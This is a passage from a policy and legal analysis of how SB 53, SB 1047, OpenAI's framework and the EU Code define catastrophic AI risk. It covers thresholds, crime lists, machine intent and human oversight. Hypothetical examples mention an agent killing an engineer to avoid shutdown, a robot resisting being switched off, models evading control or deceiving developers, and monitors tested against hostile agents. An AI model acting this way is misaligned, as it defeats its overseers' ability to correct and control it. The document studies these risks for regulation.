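| One hospital's deaths over two years | 2,000 | 3 | No |
| One day's deaths in all hospitals | 730 | About 8 | No |
| One week's deaths in all hospitals | About 104 | About 58 | Yes |
| All deaths from the same model | 1 | 6,000 | Yes |

Most people would probably choose one of the first two rows. A week is an arbitrary unit, and nobody would naturally call two years of unconnected errors in 2,000 buildings a single incident. The last row becomes more plausible if all the errors have one origin, such as a bad update. People call the CrowdStrike crashes one incident, although they affected 8.5 million computers, because one file caused them all and they happened close together.

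SB 53's grammar makes the count even less certain, because the words "arising from a single incident" could limit property damage alone. American courts sometimes follow the last-antecedent rule, a rule of thumb that a qualifying phrase modifies only the words just before it, which here concern property. On that reading, neither the single-incident rule nor the list of dangerous conduct would apply to deaths, so the risk of case B's 6,000 deaths could count as a catastrophic risk.

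The rule of thumb gives way to context, and in this context the better reading is that the single-incident rule covers deaths too, so case B fails it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, supports this reading by putting a comma before "in a single incident", as Davis Wright Tremaine does for Illinois. The bill's July version also supports it. There, the phrase introduced a separately defined list of dangerous capabilities, and legislators writing a bill about weapons and loss of control can't have meant that list to have no bearing on deaths.

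The July version also covered scattered harms more broadly, because it counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature later cut the last five words. If a model ran a fraud without human supervision and cheated 10,000 people of $150,000 each, the damage would total $1.5 billion, and theft by false pretense is on California's list. The fraud would count as one scheme under the July wording, but under the final law a developer could argue that it was 10,000 separate incidents. A court might still call the whole fraud one incident, but the developer would point out that the legislature had removed the word "scheme".

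Insurers and their customers have fought over the same question for decades, because many policies set their limits per "occurrence". The best-known dispute followed the attack on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. The developer Larry Silverstein had leased the site that July and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. If the two plane strikes, less than 20 minutes apart, counted as two occurrences, the cover would double to about $7 billion.

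Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the number of occurrences depended on which draft form each had used. One form defined an occurrence as all the losses from one cause or one series of similar causes, whatever the time or area involved. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the attack was a single occurrence under that definition. Another form left the word undefined, and the court sent the question to a jury, which decided in 2004 that there had been two occurrences for nine insurers without the definition. Silverstein could collect at most about $4.6 billion.

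A dispute over asbestos is closer to case B. General Electric had sold turbines with asbestos insulation, and thousands of people sued over their exposure at many sites. The company wanted to treat its failure to warn them as one occurrence. New York's highest court held in 2007 that each person's exposure was a separate occurrence. Courts elsewhere in the US have sometimes treated the decision to make and sell a product as the single occurrence instead.

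Insurance cases are only a loose guide to a safety statute, since judges in those cases try to work out what the two parties agreed. Still, they suggest that defining "incident" would settle most of the argument. The wording that made the World Trade Center attack one occurrence would plausibly make case B one occurrence too, if the hospitals' errors shared a cause. Silverstein wanted a higher count because it increased his coverage. A developer under SB 53 would usually want a higher count too, because splitting a harm into more incidents makes each one smaller and may keep them all below the threshold.

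Disaster records have the same problem. EM-DAT, an international disaster database run from the University of Louvain in Belgium, has traditionally included an event if at least 10 people died, at least 100 people were affected, or a government declared an emergency or asked for international help. A landslide that kills three people in a remote village may meet none of these criteria, and a thousand such landslides would also be left out because the criteria apply to each event separately. Droughts have no clear first or last day, and many of their victims die of malnutrition or disease, so the recorded deaths can be far too low even when the database includes the drought.

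A disaster has to meet only one of EM-DAT's criteria, so a drought with no recorded deaths can still enter the database through an appeal for aid. In the 1990s, researchers in Latin America developed DesInventar, a system for national databases that has no minimum event size and therefore picks up small local losses. It needs far more data collection, and a law that made companies assess every harm down to a single injury would be costly for much the same reason.

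### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no single-incident rule. The threshold of thousands of deaths in its footnote doesn't require that they happen together, and some of its threat models include the combined harm from many separate attacks. OpenAI describes the danger from a model with High cybersecurity capability partly as a greater volume of existing kinds of cyberattack. The High threshold in biology and chemistry concerns the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks. The definition of autonomous replication, one of the research categories, refers to illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm.

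The last of the five criteria for a Tracked Category requires the outcome to be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm therefore meets this criterion only if it can't be repaired, while a sudden harm meets it either way.

| | People can remedy it | No feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt at once** | Passes (a cyberattack that cuts off power for a week) | Passes (the release of a deadly pathogen) |
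| **Felt slowly** | Fails (a billing error that overcharges millions until someone fixes it) | Passes (a permanent loss of control over AI systems) |

The "irremediable" half of the criterion seems to affect what OpenAI tracks. Self-improvement injures nobody directly, so it would be hard to classify as instantaneous, but OpenAI described the risk as "potentially irremediable" when it made self-improvement a Tracked Category.

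Case E passes this criterion too. The change takes 20 years, but by the end people can no longer reverse it. Case E fails the severity criterion, which measures severity by deaths and economic damage. It would also fail SB 53's single-incident rule, which makes no exception for permanent harm.

Case B is harder to place. Each of the 6,000 deaths is immediate and irreversible, so the criterion, read literally, might let the case through. But the criterion is presumably meant to exclude harms that people would have time to notice and stop, and a hospital could switch the model off after the first few deaths. On that reading, case B fails. It might well fail the "net new" criterion anyway, since medical errors killed thousands of people long before frontier AI.

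Assessors have to judge in advance whether a harm is "irremediable", when nearly every slow harm looks repairable. A hospital that adopted a diagnostic model three months ago can stop using it. After ten years, it may have no staff left who can do the work without the model, and stopping could kill more patients than carrying on. The remedy is still possible in principle, but it may no longer be feasible. OpenAI refers to a lack of "feasible measures" without specifying whether OpenAI, its customers or a government would have to find them feasible. An assessor who assumes a quick and competent response will exclude many more slow harms than one who assumes delay.

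OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing the five criteria, so the idea is not unique to one company. The criteria may also change. OpenAI announced changes to its framework in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In it, OpenAI promises to bring together safeguards across training and deployment but doesn't mention the criteria for choosing categories.

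### The case for a high bar

OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size. That argument is strong only if a few enormous disasters, rather than many small accidents, account for most of the expected deaths, and an F–N curve shows whether they do.

Suppose accidents can kill anywhere from one person to a million, and the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths is proportional to 1/Nᵃ. Large accidents become rare faster as a increases. At a = 1, accidents with at least ten times as many deaths are a tenth as frequent. The table gives the share of all expected deaths that come from accidents above California's threshold, and the share from accidents above 2,000 deaths, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "thousands".

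| Exponent a | Share from accidents with more than 50 deaths | Share from accidents with more than 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (large accidents fairly common) | 99% | 96% |
| 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 1.5 (large accidents very rare) | 14% | 2% |

With an exponent of 0.5, an assessor could ignore every accident below 2,000 deaths and still address nearly all the expected deaths. With an exponent of 1.5, the same threshold would miss almost all of them. Wars resemble the 0.5 case, since the two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in wars between states over the past two centuries. Medical errors, which mostly kill patients one at a time, are closer to the 1.5 case. Nobody has enough data to draw the curve for AI as a whole, and there may be no single curve. A threshold of 50 deaths could capture nearly all the expected deaths from engineered pandemics and almost none of those from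 bad medical advice.

Another argument for a high threshold is that people can learn from small, frequent harms as they happen. Hospitals investigate deaths, patients sue, and medical regulators withdraw products. An engineered pandemic would do too much harm for people to rely on learning from repeated cases, so assessment before release is more valuable there. This is a good reason to leave most medical errors to medical regulators, and it's probably the best argument against including case B in a law on catastrophic risk.

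The reply depends on somebody adding up the deaths across hospitals. Each hospital in case B would see three in two years, few enough to attribute to chance. If a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, the added risk would be about 1 in 6,700 per patient, which is above the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public. A hospital patient may reasonably accept more risk than someone living near a nuclear power station, particularly if the model also saves lives. But only someone with figures from many hospitals could make that comparison, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to collect them.

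## Lists of crimes and weapons

SB 53 counts a harm, however large, only if the model helped with one of the four weapon types, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without supervision. This is a closed list because it covers only what it names. An open list also requires the assessor to look for other harms.

### Why drafters borrow from criminal law

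Crimes have legal definitions, and California courts have been deciding what counts as murder or extortion since the 1850s. A developer's lawyers can therefore look up most of the answers, which they couldn't do for a phrase like "grave harm to society". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a similar point about SB 53's whistleblower protections. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wrote that existing protections depend on illegality "so there are clear lines", and complained that people could disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger".

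Open-ended clauses cause the same worry. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, an explainer about the vetoed bill, one reader argued that courts could easily stretch "other grave harms" to suit the politics of the day. The reply was that courts would follow the text.

California began narrowing its list of crimes before SB 1047 passed. According to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an early draft of the bill covered anything an autonomous model did "that would be criminal if done by a human".

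The Assembly committee defended SB 53's list on the basis of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. It argued that each item used to require expert knowledge. This is a good reason to list weapons and cyberattacks, but the list also includes murder and theft, which have never needed much expertise. The committee also noted that models can act with little human prompting, but that would be just as good a reason to list bribery or arson.

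"Cyberattack", an important item on SB 53's list, doesn't come from criminal law. California has no crime by that name, and SB 53 doesn't define the word. The nearest offense is unauthorized access to computers, which may be narrower or wider than what the legislature meant.

### Grave acts outside the list

Suppose that a model does each of the following without supervision, using access that its user gave it.

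| Act | Where California law forbids it | Why the four crimes may not cover it | A version that would be on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casting mail ballots in other people's names | Elections Code | A vote is not property, so this is hard to call theft | Breaking into the election computers (cyberattack) |
| Bribing an inspector to approve an unsafe dam | Penal Code | Extortion requires force, fear or abuse of office | Threatening the inspector (extortion) |
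| Secretly recording millions of private calls | Penal Code | Nobody loses any property | Using the recordings for blackmail (extortion) |
| Wrecking a refinery through its own control system | Penal Code | The model takes nothing | Trying to injure the workers (assault) |

The dam example shows how arbitrary the results can be. If the dam collapses and kills 200 people, the harm is well above the threshold. A prosecutor might call the deaths murder, but would have to show a guilty state of mind, which is hard to apply to software. If the deaths don't count as murder, they fall outside the list because the inspector was bribed rather than threatened. Election fraud and surveillance may also fall below the threshold, since they don't necessarily cause deaths or property damage.

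The clause on evading control fills some of these gaps. A model that bribes the inspector against its user's instructions has plausibly evaded the user's control, so no listed crime is needed. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that bribes the inspector because its user told it to. A regulator could argue that the model has evaded the developer's control by breaking the developer's rules, and SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires courts to interpret the act liberally. But then almost any misuse would count, and the legislature would hardly have needed to list weapons and crimes separately. The clause probably covers models that disobey their users but not models that follow a bad user's instructions.

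SB 53's weapons clause also has gaps. An analysis by the California Senate Public Safety Committee lists the state's violent felonies, which include explosions that injure people as well as offenses involving weapons of mass destruction. A truck bomb or a swarm of armed drones could kill more than 50 people, but the clause doesn't cover expert help in building either. The marginal risk from AI is a fair reason to leave out truck bombs, which people have built for decades without it, but a weaker reason to leave out drones that choose their own targets.

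SB 1047 would have covered the bribe and the wrecked refinery if they caused enough harm, because both are intentional crimes under the Penal Code. Its crimes clause might have missed the ballots, since most of California's election crimes are in a different code. Only its open clause on other grave harms would have applied regardless of which code contained the offense.

### Catastrophes made of lawful acts

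A longer list could include bribery, election fraud and the rest. A deeper objection is that no list of crimes could ever be long enough:

1. Criminal law names wrongs that people have already committed against each other.
2. Some AI catastrophes would consist of lawful acts.
3. A list of crimes therefore cannot cover those catastrophes.

The conclusion follows from the claim about lawful acts alone. The claim about criminal law explains why such catastrophes are likely to exist and why legislators may be slow to forbid them.

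The history of criminal law gives that claim some support. Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, during the Holocaust, and the United Nations adopted its convention against the crime in 1948. California's list of violent felonies had nine categories when it took effect, according to the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *Staff Memorandum 2025-12* (2025), and now has more than 20. Legislators can extend closed lists, but they often do so after somebody has committed the crime.

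Legislatures sometimes outlaw an act before anyone is known to have done it, as Britain did with human reproductive cloning in 2001. More importantly, existing crimes cover new methods. Killing someone with a pathogen designed by AI is murder, just as killing them with a knife is, so criminal law already covers most catastrophes in which somebody deliberately kills people. It helps much less when the outcome itself is new. In case E, for instance, people lose the ability to change course, and no crime corresponds to that loss.

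Surveillance is the clearest present-day example of a grave harm that could be lawful. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that where AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* explains that agencies need only a procurement contract, and that the data can include locations people share with weather apps. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic* describes the Department of Homeland Security buying location data from ads in mobile games. Agencies could already buy such data, but combining it took many analysts. AI could let a small office combine millions of lawful purchases into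 profiles of nearly everyone.

Amodei thinks Congress should change the law. The House passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a warrant for many such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). Even a new crime would not be added to SB 53's list automatically, because the list names particular offenses. SB 1047 referred to the Penal Code in general, so its coverage would probably have grown as legislators added crimes to the code.

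A better objection is that few catastrophes stay lawful throughout. In March 1933, Germany's parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler make laws without it, but the police had arrested many Communist deputies and stormtroopers surrounded the building. A modern seizure of power would probably also involve threats or violence at some point. But SB 53's definition would cover it only if the model itself carried out a listed crime unsupervised, or evaded control. If a model only told soldiers whom to arrest, the soldiers would be the ones committing the crimes.

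The argument also applies only to lists of crimes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's definition does not require a clear violation of the law, as in its clause on evading control. Legislators could likewise name "concentration of power" without tying it to a crime. They had some warning, since the Assembly committee's analysis discusses market concentration, labor disruption and the use of AI to suppress dissent as systemic risks, but the findings in SB 53 attribute catastrophic risk only to "malicious uses and malfunctions".

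### The exclusion of lawful federal activity

SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The definition in SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, had no such exclusion. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

SB 53's exclusion for the federal government means developers don't have to assess the risk at all. One reason for the exclusion is that the US Constitution gives states little power to regulate the federal government, and another is that developers can't publish details of classified work. But SB 53 regulates developers, and it already lets them redact documents for national security without excusing them from assessing the risk.

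Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, cites the atomic tests in Nevada as lawful federal activity that killed people. The whistleblower section of SB 53 repeats the exclusion of lawful federal activity, so the act's protection for reporting catastrophic risks would not cover an employee who warned of a comparable danger from AI. Luskin argues that employees need that protection even when the government is acting lawfully.

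In military use, the exclusion matters most for weapons and cyber operations. If a federal laboratory used a model to design a nuclear weapon, the model would be giving help that SB 53 lists, but the exclusion would keep the risk from counting as long as the work was lawful. It would do the same for an unsupervised cyberattack that the military had lawfully ordered. The exclusion changes little for killing in war, because a lawful killing is not murder. In all these cases, the developer has to predict whether the government's future conduct will be lawful, usually without knowing what the government plans to do.

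Removing the exclusion would not bring mass surveillance into the definition, because buying data is not a listed crime and does not cause deaths. The same is true of a government's use of AI to concentrate power. Still, lawfulness is a poor safeguard in that case, because a government with enough power can rewrite the laws meant to limit it.

A 2026 dispute showed how much can depend on the word "lawful". In January the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) pointed out that permission to do anything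 legal gives the Pentagon sweeping discretion when Congress has set so few limits. It added that OpenAI's deal, as it stood at the start of March, did not explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data. In a court brief, the American Civil Liberties Union (2026) and another civil liberties group argued that existing law doesn't protect people from AI surveillance, which makes limits set by companies critical. But those limits are only contract terms, and a customer can look for a supplier without them.

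### How a list travels

Companies copy legal lists into their own policies, sometimes putting items in odd places. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its basic description of loss of control from the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It adds two items from California law: evading control, and autonomous conduct that would be one of the four crimes if a person did it.

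The combination doesn't quite make sense. If a model acts autonomously, its theft counts as loss of control even when its user ordered it to steal. A model that pays bribes on its user's orders is equally under control, but the description omits bribery because California left it out.

The copied list of crimes may have little effect on testing. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend on how well a model can carry out long projects, deceive people and avoid detection, and none of them mentions a particular crime. A model that scored highly would presumably be good at bribery as well as theft. The list has more effect on which scenarios the company must consider.

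Copying SB 53's list of harms would be harder to undo at the federal level. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that Congress can take years to update a law even when everyone agrees on the change. It proposed letting a federal agency adjust which models, developers and incidents a law based on SB 53 would cover, but did not mention the list of harms.

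### The EU's open list

The EU's Code of Practice combines a short closed list with an open one. A company that signs it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others, in three steps:

1. List the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company has to take account of past incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).
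2. Analyze the nature and sources of each risk, such as how fast it could develop and how hard it would be to reverse.
3. Decide which of the risks are systemic.

The Code gives the company examples to draw on, including major accidents, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. It also names "lawlessness" as a possible source of risk, instead of listing crimes. Samwald and colleagues define lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or for people's legally protected interests. This definition covers bribery and election fraud without listing them.

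Case E would be hard to overlook in such a search, since it affects society as a whole and can't be reversed. Case B, the 6,000 hospital deaths, could qualify as a risk to public health. Either could still be dropped at the last step, where the company itself decides which risks are systemic. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the developer in case B could argue that older models make medical errors too. The EU's rules also have a gap for governments, since the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

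The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The act is binding. The European Commission could begin enforcing the act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

An open list works only if companies search for risks beyond those listed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company could do this. The company always assesses the four named risks, then selects others and publishes its reasons for including or excluding them. The August version mentioned concentration of power among the risks to consider, but the matching passage in the November version has no examples.

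OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only the four risk categories the Code requires. OpenAI writes that it chose them through a "holistic risk assessment process" involving its own research and outside experts. It may have considered other risks and rejected them for good reasons, but it doesn't name any. The framework is a public summary, and the full version that the Code requires OpenAI to give EU regulators may contain more.

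Other companies had not gone much further by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared five company frameworks with the Code. Meta planned workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other domains posed severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had no comparable process for finding new risk domains, although Anthropic and OpenAI used adversarial testing and paid outsiders to report flaws. Those methods can find new ways for a model to misbehave, but they are unlikely to reveal a harm like case E, in which every model does what its users want.

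## Intent, human oversight and accidents

For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove a mental element, meaning the defendant's state of mind, as well as the act. The same fatal shot can be murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on what the shooter knew and intended. A harm definition that uses crimes from the penal code also takes on their mental elements, and nobody has settled how those apply to software.

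### Degrees of fault

In each example below, an engineer cuts the power to part of a city and a hospital patient dies.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wants the result or, in much of the law, knows it is practically certain | The engineer cuts the power to kill the patient |
| Recklessness | The person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway | The engineer knows the hospital's backup generator is broken but wants to finish a repair early |
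| Gross negligence | The person's care falls far below a reasonable standard | The engineer never checks what is in the district |
| Negligence | The person's care falls below a reasonable standard | The engineer checks the map but misreads a label that a careful colleague would have read correctly |

Courts can't observe any of these states directly. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer intent from conduct and circumstances, and sometimes impute it to defendants, such as corporations, that have no mind.

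SB 1047's clause on crimes required at least gross negligence, so it excluded harm caused by ordinary negligence, however many people died. A big enough disaster might still have qualified under the bill's catch-all clause.

SB 53 names murder, assault, extortion and theft, each of which requires a particular mental state. Murder in California generally requires malice, meaning either an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for human life. A person who kills through gross negligence commits involuntary manslaughter, which SB 53 doesn't name. Theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, so a bookkeeper who pays the wrong account by mistake has not committed theft.

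### Two readings of "if committed by a human"

SB 53 applies to unsupervised conduct that would be one of these crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The act doesn't specify that human's state of mind. On an outward-conduct reading, an assessor considers only the model's actions and their results. On a state-of-mind reading, the assessor also assumes the human had the model's information and aims, so far as anyone can work them out, and decides whether that person would be guilty.

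Suppose an AI agent running a power grid without supervision disconnects a district, and 300 people die. The table covers only the clauses on crimes.

| Why the agent disconnected the district | SB 53, outward conduct | SB 53, state of mind | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread one sensor | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| It skipped every routine check | Covered | Not covered (manslaughter) | Covered |
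| It predicted the deaths and went ahead to save money | Covered | Covered (murder) | Covered |
| It wanted to kill an engineer who was about to shut it down | Covered | Covered (murder) | Covered |

The word "conduct" and the legislature's evident wish to cover machines both favor the outward reading. If models have no states of mind, the state-of-mind reading could leave the clause with nothing to apply to. But outward conduct alone can't distinguish murder from manslaughter or from a lawful killing in self-defense, and legislators who wanted to cover every killing could have written "homicide". The state-of-mind reading is probably better, because an act has to meet all the elements of murder before it "would constitute the crime". Under that reading, the clause doesn't cover an unsupervised agent that kills by mistake.

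*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different phrase that would cover the mistake. It discusses agents whose actions "would be illegal if performed by humans", which includes torts as well as crimes. A tort is a civil wrong that the victim can sue over, such as negligently killing someone. The agent that misread a sensor might have acted illegally in this sense even though it committed no crime.

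### When a machine intends something

The state-of-mind reading requires a way to tell what a machine intends. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a causal definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose, using invented figures, that the payout is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 40. Burning it is worth 60 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were sure to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still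 be worth 0 and he would still burn it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

In the formal version, an agent chooses a policy π over an alternative π′, and U is the value of the result to the agent. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The last condition excludes side effects while allowing for people who act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues also restrict the test to the circumstances in which the agent's choice made a difference, so that an agent doesn't intend something that would have happened anyway. Steps towards a goal do count. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist.

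Researchers can apply a version of this definition without looking inside a model, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took the change as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical attention.

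One objection is that the definition includes only outcomes the agent wants. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it doesn't need the passengers to die, so their deaths are unintended under this definition. The law would still treat them as murder. The same is true of the grid agent that predicted deaths and went ahead to save money. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they define only this direct kind of intent.

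The behavioral test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. But GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. The test matches the formal definition only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its situation, and Ward and colleagues consider it unclear how far language models fit that description.

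Accidents, however, are clearly unintended under this definition of intention. Suppose the grid agent misread a sensor. Even if the 300 deaths were guaranteed to happen anyway, it would have no reason to act differently, so it didn't intend them. A better account of machine intention would help prosecutors and assessors recognize a model that intends to kill, but a definition of harm that requires intent would still exclude accidents.

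### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should stop looking for real intentions in AI programs. Where the law requires an intention, they propose presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a person, they propose holding those who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care.

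Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers people's actual thoughts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, because fear of prosecution might otherwise keep people from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be scared into silence. They add that a company shouldn't get a lighter duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

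Applying the presumption to SB 53 would reverse the result for the grid agent. Deaths are a foreseeable consequence of disconnecting a district, so the law would treat the agent as having intended them, and deaths caused by the misread sensor could count as "murder". This erases the distinction between a murder and an accident. Ayres and Balkin cite a tort rule under which someone who knows that harm is substantially certain counts as having wanted it, but foreseeability is a much weaker condition. Any large fleet of self-driving cars will foreseeably kill somebody, and calling each crash intentional would not help an assessor identify which fleets are dangerous.

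The reasonable-care rule avoids that problem because it applies to the company instead of the program. But the rule is for judging what a company did, and a harm definition has to classify outcomes before anyone knows what the company will do.

Gervais and Nay argue that denying that AI systems can have intentions underestimates how often the law already constructs intent. For instance, a company can be bound by a contract that its software made with no human review, because the decision to use the software supplies the intent. Gervais and Nay would weigh several factors to decide when a system's conduct is intentional for a given legal purpose, and would hold people responsible for that conduct. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of denying that AI systems can have intentions, but Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs, so the two positions are closer than they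 sound.

Both of Ayres and Balkin's rules leave room to argue about what was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, predicts that developers will claim a harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way, and argues that accepting that claim would misplace responsibility. The same dispute could arise under SB 53, which covers only "foreseeable" risks.

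### What counts as meaningful oversight

SB 53's clause on crimes and cyberattacks applies only when a model has no meaningful human oversight. This limit is reasonable because a person who checks a model's work may catch its mistakes, and if something goes wrong, there is someone to hold responsible under existing law.

The act doesn't define "meaningful", though, and human approval can provide very little oversight. If a grid agent proposes 400 actions in an eight-hour shift and an operator has to approve each one, the operator has 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough to look at a map. With 4,000 actions, the operator has about seven seconds for each. People who rarely see a machine make a mistake also tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias.

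In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Somebody had the job of supervising the car, but it's hard to say whether that was meaningful human supervision.

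The uncertainty gives developers and their customers a way to avoid the clause. A customer who adds an approval button can argue that the clause no longer applies, even if nobody reads what they approve. SB 1047 made this argument harder to make because it also covered conduct under "limited" oversight.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers a stricter test and lists human approval as a possible safeguard. OpenAI suggests demonstrating that oversight works with studies showing that users with the right expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. A regulator could define meaningful oversight by a similar test, planting errors among an agent's proposals and counting how many the operators catch.

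### Case C and the missing category

In Case C, a supervised grid agent makes a mistake that kills 300 people. That is enough deaths to meet SB 53's threshold, but the case involves none of the three kinds of conduct the act lists. The agent didn't help anyone with a weapon. It didn't evade anyone's control, because the operator approved its actions and could have refused. The clause on crimes doesn't apply if the operator's approval was meaningful.

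Even if a court decided that the approval was meaningless, the agent would still have killed by mistake, which isn't murder on the state-of-mind reading. Case C therefore falls outside the definition for two independent reasons, and removing the oversight condition alone wouldn't be enough to include it.

The developer would also not have to report the blackout afterwards, however many people died. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53, and a mistake made under human supervision is not one of them. The four are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

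Here, an accident is a harmful event that nobody intended and that the model wasn't aiming for. It differs from misuse, which requires a person who wants to do something harmful, and from misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In case C, the operator and the model are both working to keep the lights on, but the model relies on incorrect information.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, but no separate group for accidents. OpenAI calls these "two of the main ways" that risks arise, so it doesn't claim they are the only ones. Some of the misalignment safeguards could also catch honest mistakes, including training a model to estimate its own uncertainty. But many of the suggested tests involve an opponent. For example, red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, might pose as a hostile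 agent to see whether the monitors detect it. A monitor that spots sabotage well won't necessarily spot an honest mistake, which involves no deception. In OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, the section on public release still pairs misuse with misalignment.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety treats mistakes as a separate area of risk. One of its examples is an agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment because it argues that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and a gradual rollout, should work well against mistakes. That argument is fair for a single agent doing a well-understood job, but weaker for systems in which small faults combine.

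### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his terms, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone does their job well. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

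At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other instrument readings suggested the system had too much water, so the operators cut the emergency supply, and about half the reactor core melted. People supervised the plant throughout, but they made the accident worse because they relied on misleading instruments. The operator in case C may have the same problem, because approval adds no independent check if the agent and the operator both rely on one faulty sensor.

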